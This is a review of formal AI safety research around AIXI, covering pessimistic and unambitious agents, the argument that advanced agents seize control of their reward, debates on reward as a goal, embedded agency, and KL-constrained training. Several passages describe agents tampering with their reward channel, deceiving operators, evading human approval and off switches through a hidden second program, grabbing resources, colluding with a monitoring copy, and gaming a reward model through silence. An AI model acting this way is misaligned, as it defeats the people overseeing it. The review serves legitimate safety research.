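Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed the actions that Mentee takes by itself. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

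where 𝓜^β is the set of models it kept. Suppose three models have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they value the best available action at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. AIXI would average these to 0.79. A pessimist with β = 0.85 needs only the first two models, which cover 0.9, so it values the action at 0.8. With β = 0.95 it needs all three and values the action at 0.1.

The agent then compares this figure with what it thinks the mentor would achieve, say 0.5. The less pessimistic agent acts by itself, since 0.8 is higher. The more pessimistic one defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst case plus a random positive amount. If that amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, the gap of 0.4 gives a 20% chance of deferring at each step. The agent is certain to defer only when the worst case of every available action is exactly 0.

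That certainty makes the safety theorem work. Let E be any event, such as a catastrophe nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$P\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

over the agent's whole lifetime. Here w(μ) is the prior probability the agent gives to the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause E. If the mentor never does, E probably never happens.

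The proof uses an imaginary environment that matches the true one until E first occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until E occurs, this environment predicts everything as well as the true one does, so evidence never counts against it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent has to keep this environment among its models. Any action that would cause E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent picks another action or calls the mentor. Under the dogmatic prior, a belief in this kind of hell stopped AIXI from ever testing an arbitrary policy. Here the belief is useful because it stops the agent from causing events that have never happened.

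The theorem holds even if nobody can describe E or recognize it when it occurs. But some program must be able to detect E from the history and the chosen action, within the time and memory limits that the designers set when they choose the agent's class of models. The true environment must also belong to that class.

The size of β is a more serious problem. The constant c_E is the prior weight of the imaginary environment divided by that of the true one. If describing E adds 30 bits to the program, and each bit halves the weight as it does for AIXI, c_E is about one in a billion. Even an agent almost certain of the true environment would then need 1 − β to be about 10⁻¹¹ for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time at the start to raise w(μ), but this doesn't raise c_E, because both environments predict the same observations. For any fixed β, some events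 are too complicated for the bound to cover.

A pessimistic agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often, but it doesn't become a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This event is unprecedented, and it happens with probability 1. When β is high enough for the bound to apply, the mentor's own flip will therefore usually be the one that convinces the observer, after the agent's choices have brought the evidence close to the threshold. The theorem permits this because it restricts only who takes the last step before the event.

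### The unambitious agent

A cautious agent may still seek power if it has seen that power leads to reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to remove this incentive in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* with a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in replies and rewards. It works in short episodes and tries to maximize only the reward in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first, and the reward for every remaining step is 0.

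Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step, or 7 in total. BoMAI could spend six steps persuading the operator to go out and seize control of its reward supply. Even at 0.7 per step, it would finish with 4.2 instead of 7, because it doesn't count anything that happens after the door opens. It would therefore reject the plan even without a rule against it. An agent that also counted the next 1,000 steps would lose the same 2.8 but gain 300 by raising its later rewards from 0.7 to 1 per step.

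This argument describes BoMAI's real situation, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs, and it has to learn that the outside world can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example of how this learning could go wrong. One model predicts the reward that the operator types in, and another predicts the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly. If BoMAI believed the second model, it could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

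BoMAI's prior favours the first model by penalizing memory used during an episode. Between episodes, a model may use unlimited memory to compute how events in the room affected the outside world. During an episode it has a fixed number of memory cells, and each extra cell multiplies its prior weight by a factor below 1. If the factor is 1/2, a model that needs ten extra cells to track events outside the room has about a thousandth of the prior weight it would have without them.

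According to the theorem, the probability that BoMAI plans only with "benign" models from some episode onwards tends to 1 as this penalty becomes more severe. In a benign model, the current episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that actions in that episode have influenced. By a separate theorem, BoMAI's reward is eventually at least as high as that of a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes of exploration.

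The safety result depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption: every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. This is plausible, because tracking the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, but a single exception would break the proof. They found that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simple games and control tasks, which is weak evidence about models of a sealed room with a person in it.

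The theorem also gives no bound on how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, has only an informal argument about the period before then. A dangerous plan requires detailed knowledge of the outside world, and BoMAI would presumably learn the simpler fact that rewards stop when the door opens before it gained that knowledge.

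BoMAI's lack of ambition does not make its answers true. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception correctable and suggest asking BoMAI, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal. They assume that people will discover the deception before they do serious harm by acting on the proposal.

### The textbook and the lecture

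Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) brought the theory together in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook of about 500 pages for late undergraduates. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's first book, with gentler explanations of the background and an account of the following 20 years. Chapter 15 in Part VI, "AGI Safety", is devoted to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The book ends with a philosophical discussion of whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what might follow.

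In a 2024 lecture on artificial superintelligence (ASI), "ASI Safety via AIXI", Hutter presented his own selection of the safety results. According to the condensed transcript in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he left aside the social and economic risks of AI and considered only systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. He also covered the agent's own safety, in case such a system becomes conscious.

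He began with wireheading and suggested, among other remedies, randomizing the reward function so that the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. He then discussed agents with no incentive to change their goals, followed by unsafe exploration, where he recommended pessimism and a mentor for risky decisions. Next he covered unambitious agents with short episodes, and finally agents that prefer to shut themselves down once they become too powerful. These results concern different agents, so their guarantees don't automatically combine. For example, the theorem about BoMAI doesn't cover an agent that plans for the worst case over an unlimited future.

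Hutter also told his audience that his papers and books prove AIXI to be the most intelligent agent "in a reasonable way", and that nobody had yet found a flaw in the definition. In a paper nine years earlier, he and Leike had shown that AIXI can score close to the minimum if the measure of intelligence uses a different universal machine.

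## Whether the theorems apply to real AI systems, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about AIXI and its relatives concern agents that follow a formula exactly, and nobody can build such an agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, tried to extend the conclusion about wireheading to agents that people might build. They argued from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning far ahead in a world it has to learn about, would take control of its own reward. Cohen later said that everyone would die as a result. He defined "sufficiently advanced" as able to take over the world if it tried, and he expects this to require ability well above human level.

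### The box and the camera

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent watches the display through a camera and gets the number as its reward. Two models of the world fit its past rewards equally well. In the box model the reward is the number on the box, and in the camera model it is the number the camera records.

The designers want the agent to act on the box model. But as Cohen and Hutter explain in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), the agent can test the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 1 and the reward is 1, the box model is wrong. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees. No experiment can refute the camera model, because it correctly describes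 how the reward reaches the agent.

The argument needs these assumptions, here in simplified form:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes, so it thinks of the camera model.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally, so it runs a test that is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera model.
4. A test is possible, and cheap under either model.
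5. If nobody could find a theoretical reason why an agent can't take over its reward, an agent with enough possible actions probably can.
6. An advanced agent would beat people in a contest for that control, if the contest is winnable.

As with the delusion box, a test that gives up one step's reward is easier to justify the further ahead the agent plans. If the box always shows 0.6 and 1,000 steps remain, testing raises the agent's expected reward when it assigns the camera model a probability above about 0.15%.

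Cohen examined the assumptions one by one in a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. An agent that has only played chess might well have a strong bias against the camera model, because "the world is a chess board and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and the memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects this protective bias to disappear in economically useful agents, which have to model the real world and will probably start from a pretrained model of it.

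The cautious designs of 2019 and 2020 each break one of the assumptions. The pessimistic agent doesn't explore as the second assumption requires. BoMAI's short episodes make tests less worthwhile, and there may be a theoretical reason why it can't reach its reward from its sealed room. Cohen doubts that developers will adopt such restrictions unless they are worried about this particular argument. He gave a 10% chance, which he called optimistic, that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the argument would happen to break an assumption anyway. His overall estimate was at least a 39% chance of existential catastrophe. That figure also depends on his guesses about laws, enforcement and international politics, so it is much less secure than the argument about the camera.

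He also argued that two familiar safeguards wouldn't help. Requiring a person to approve every action wouldn't, because the agent would already need a plan made of harmless-looking actions to escape notice. An off switch wouldn't help if the agent had secretly started a second program to secure its reward channel, because that program would keep running after the agent stopped.

### Resources after wireheading

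An agent that controls its camera still has to keep it working. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage it, and Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the risk slightly. If the chance of losing the camera is one in a million, an agent that maximizes expected reward still gains by reducing it to one in ten million. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

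The energy argument supports Hutter's conjecture that a wireheaded agent would go on acquiring resources. The opposing guess, that it would become a nearly idle feedback loop, may describe a different kind of agent. An agent that counts future rewards loses something if anyone interrupts them, whereas a hedonistic agent, which can rewrite its goal and judges the future by the new one, has nothing left to protect. The energy argument doesn't prove the conjecture, because it assumes that the agent cares about the distant future and that extra protection never loses the agent more reward than it saves.

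### Whether trained networks pursue reward

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but engineers only use reward to train a neural network. The AI researcher Alex Turner put the resulting objection in the title of a post, "Reward is not the optimization target". In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, a program changes the network's weights θ after an action a by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

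where h is the history, r is the reward that followed and α is a small step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The training program needs the reward as an input, but the network may never see it. Training strengthens whatever habits and aims led to reward, and these need not include a desire for reward itself.

This kind of training also can't directly reinforce an action the network never tries. AIXI could work out from its models that tampering would increase its reward, but a trained network would first have to tamper by chance or arrive at the idea by generalizing from something else.

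Cohen replied with the example of an agent that is repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rewards to work out what produces reward, and then do more of that. His opponents answered that people manage this with prior ideas about what counts as success in a game. Cohen thinks a player who treats reward as evidence of success and then pursues success is still deliberately optimizing reward. He argues that once an agent has this strategy, it will try it elsewhere and find that it works.

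The example shows that a very capable agent must be able to reason about where reward comes from, but not that it would want reward for its own sake in every other setting. That depends on how training generalizes. An agent that treats reward only as evidence isn't necessarily safe either, since Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that such an agent can gain by tampering with the evidence.

Turner's side also pointed out that people don't devote their lives to maximizing dopamine, the brain's nearest equivalent of reward. Cohen answered that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Many human desires are innate, such as sexual attraction, which people feel before any experience could have rewarded it.

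Cole Wyeth, who wrote *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, accepts that today's systems don't receive rewards while they work, but he expects this to change because AI companies want systems that keep learning during tasks that last weeks. Such a system might detect from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might show it the rewards directly to help steer it. Its position would then be much more like AIXI's, although it might still pursue something other than reward.

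### Goals that training instils

A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers intended to train into it. AIXI's designer writes the goal into the equation, so the model may leave out the most important kind of failure.

Wyeth replied that AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it can learn this wrongly. Suppose one hypothesis is that finishing tasks brings reward, and another is that this holds only until 2027, when something destructive starts to bring reward instead. Both fit all the evidence before 2027. If the exception makes the second hypothesis's program 20 bits longer, that hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's weight. But with a badly chosen universal machine, the second could outweigh the first, and AIXI would change its behavior at the start of 2027 like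 a system whose training had given it the wrong goal. A commenter, apparently Cohen, added that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but doubted that it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

A wrong belief about reward still differs from a wrong goal. If the destructive act brought no reward, AIXI would count this as evidence against its hypothesis, whereas a network that had come to value the act itself would have no reason to stop. Wyeth acknowledges that nobody can be sure trained systems robustly try to maximize reward, and he describes three ways one might fail to do so as it becomes superintelligent. Deployment might differ too much from training, the system might reconsider its goals after reflecting on its nature, or it might have been pursuing a substitute for reward all along.

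After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth became less worried about the last two. Developers reward these systems across a very wide range of tasks, and the systems are dangerous only because they generalize well. He asks why a new year would break a system's goal but not its abilities. One possible answer is that a system can learn from its mistaken predictions, but a substitute goal causes no errors to learn from as long as it agrees with reward.

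Wyeth also concedes that the AIXI framework makes him think less about giving a system the right values and more about controlling it. Theorems about AIXI can hold for real systems only approximately and in the long run, and he thinks small discrepancies would ruin an attempt to specify human values. He hopes instead to transfer cruder properties, such as short-sightedness or pessimism, to real systems. Developers need some access to a system's predictions and goals to do this. Pretrained language models provide explicit predictions, but reinforcement learning turns them into policies whose planning, if they do any, is hidden.

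### An agent inside its own world

Nate Soares, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the more basic objection that AIXI is never part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) grants that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI itself or another AIXI. A real AI system, by contrast, runs on hardware that people can copy, edit or restart.

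*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with "universes" that include the agent. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only its percepts, whereas a universe predicts both. The agent therefore also has to learn about itself, and its own choices become evidence about the world.

This changes how it treats other agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent always does better by defecting. An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability q compares

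$$3q \quad\text{with}\quad q + 5(1-q),$$

and cooperates if q is above 5/7. The universal prior encourages such expectations. If an agent takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents needs 200 bits for them, while one with two copies needs only a few more than 100. The universe with the copies therefore starts with a vastly greater weight. This is good news for cooperation, but the same reasoning might lead an AI system to cooperate with a copy that people had assigned to monitor it.

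The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is hard to satisfy when the universe contains the agent, because the agent's behavior depends on the full set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle can answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself, as when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite. With the oracle, the agents' hypotheses can include all computable universes and also universes that contain agents like themselves.

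In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think this work has addressed both AIXI's inability to consider itself and its inability to consider other AIXIs. But no practical computer can run the new agent either. The convergence theorem shows only that each agent ends up responding almost optimally to its own beliefs, which can still be wrong about actions nobody takes. The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and BoMAI assume that the agent is separate from its environment, so someone would have to prove them again for agents that are part of their universe.

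A physical agent is also smaller than its world. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on embedded versions of AIXI didn't consider learning with limited capacity. They model the agent as a finite machine that the environment simulates, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. Their agent seeks behavior that is complex but predictable from its past, and it does worse if it ever stops learning. Because the agent doesn't pursue reward, the results have little bearing on wireheading.

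Wyeth thinks embeddedness may matter less than critics expected if AI progress is gradual. So far, self-improvement has looked more like faster software engineering than like an agent rewriting itself.

### Other goals and other designs

Wyeth and Hutter were concerned that any reward maximizer might seek power at its creators' expense, so they extended AIXI to maximize any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future can't change the utility much. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once and earns 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t, it always does better to wait another step, but it earns nothing if it waits forever.

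The choice of how to interpret missing probability can also reverse what the agent does. In another of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but carries a 50% chance each time that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

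so the agent chooses safety. If stopping instead means that the agent has no idea what comes next, a pessimist assumes the lowest possible reward from then on. In this example the lowest reward is 1, which raises the value of action 2 to 4/3, and the pessimist takes the risk. Pessimism about the unknown protects an agent only if its worst case is bad enough.

The new utility functions also don't prevent wireheading by themselves, because they score histories of actions and observations, and an agent can fake its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did this with the delusion box.

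Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed AIXI's model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, given its own usual behavior, and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. It never simulates the world or plans ahead. If its set of predictors includes the true one, AIQI eventually performs within any chosen ε of the optimum. The 2022 argument starts with an agent that thinks of explanations for its rewards, but AIQI can become nearly optimal without representing any such explanation. It also has no world models for safety methods such as BoMAI's memory penalty to adjust.

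AIQI never stops taking random actions, so, like the earlier asymptotically optimal agents, it will eventually try any fatal action that stays available. For AIQI to come within 0.1 of the optimum with a discount factor of 0.9, the proof allows random actions on at most 0.1% of steps, which delays a fatal action but does not prevent it. AIQI also learns less well than AIXI from records of another agent's behavior. It may learn the value of an action when the other agent chooses all the later actions, which can differ from its value when AIQI chooses them.

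In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Wyeth, Orseau and Legg, use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They suggest that training a huge model to predict internet text approximates the predictive half of AIXI, and that adding search and planning would supply the other half. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build an engine. The scale implies little about safety, because a limit on how well any system can perform doesn't show that systems close to the limit will have AIXI's goals.

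### Staying close to a trusted policy

The most direct link to language models concerns a common precaution. Developers often start with a base model that imitates human text, train it further with reward and penalize it for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over what the new policy does, of the logarithm of its probability divided by the base model's. If the base model gives a reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, making that reply certain costs ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

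*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent can stay close to an imitation of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

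Their main theorem applies this to an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Let E be an event that has never happened before. Once it happens, there is a policy π that earns almost the highest possible utility and whose distance from the imitator ξ, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

K is the length of the shortest program for each item. The first two terms cover the utility function and a test for the event. The third covers an input to the search for a good policy, which is the target value v times the probability that the imitator assigns to the history so far. The constant d covers the rest of the code.

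The proof pairs each model of the person with a copy that behaves identically until E and then switches to maximizing utility. If the switch adds 30 bits to the model's description, each copy has at least 2^(−30) of the original's weight, and no evidence from before E can lower that share. After E, the agent can adopt the copy's behavior with a KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, even if the person would never behave that way. More training data affects the bound only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

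Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same base model played the teacher. Another program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. A fixed penalty for moving away from the base model was hard to tune, because it either had no effect or kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore capped the agent's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

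With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent spent much of its budget at the start, and once both sides had fallen silent, the pattern cost little to continue. With 10 nats, it had only moderate success in reaching the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

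| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model would show it in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. In longer conversations, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

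The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the agent's policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas silence is a simple policy even without such a search. The transcripts also can't settle Turner's objection, because a network that pursues reward and one that has learned a habit of silence would produce the same empty lines.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, related to the pessimistic agent of 2020. If three plausible models of a person give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them, while the pessimistic one uses the lowest, 0. Any agent that might take the action is then infinitely far from the imitator. If the plausible models include the true one, any agent is at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator. The lowest probabilities usually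 add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help, which it does less and less often. Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the one model that would have ruled out such a mistake.
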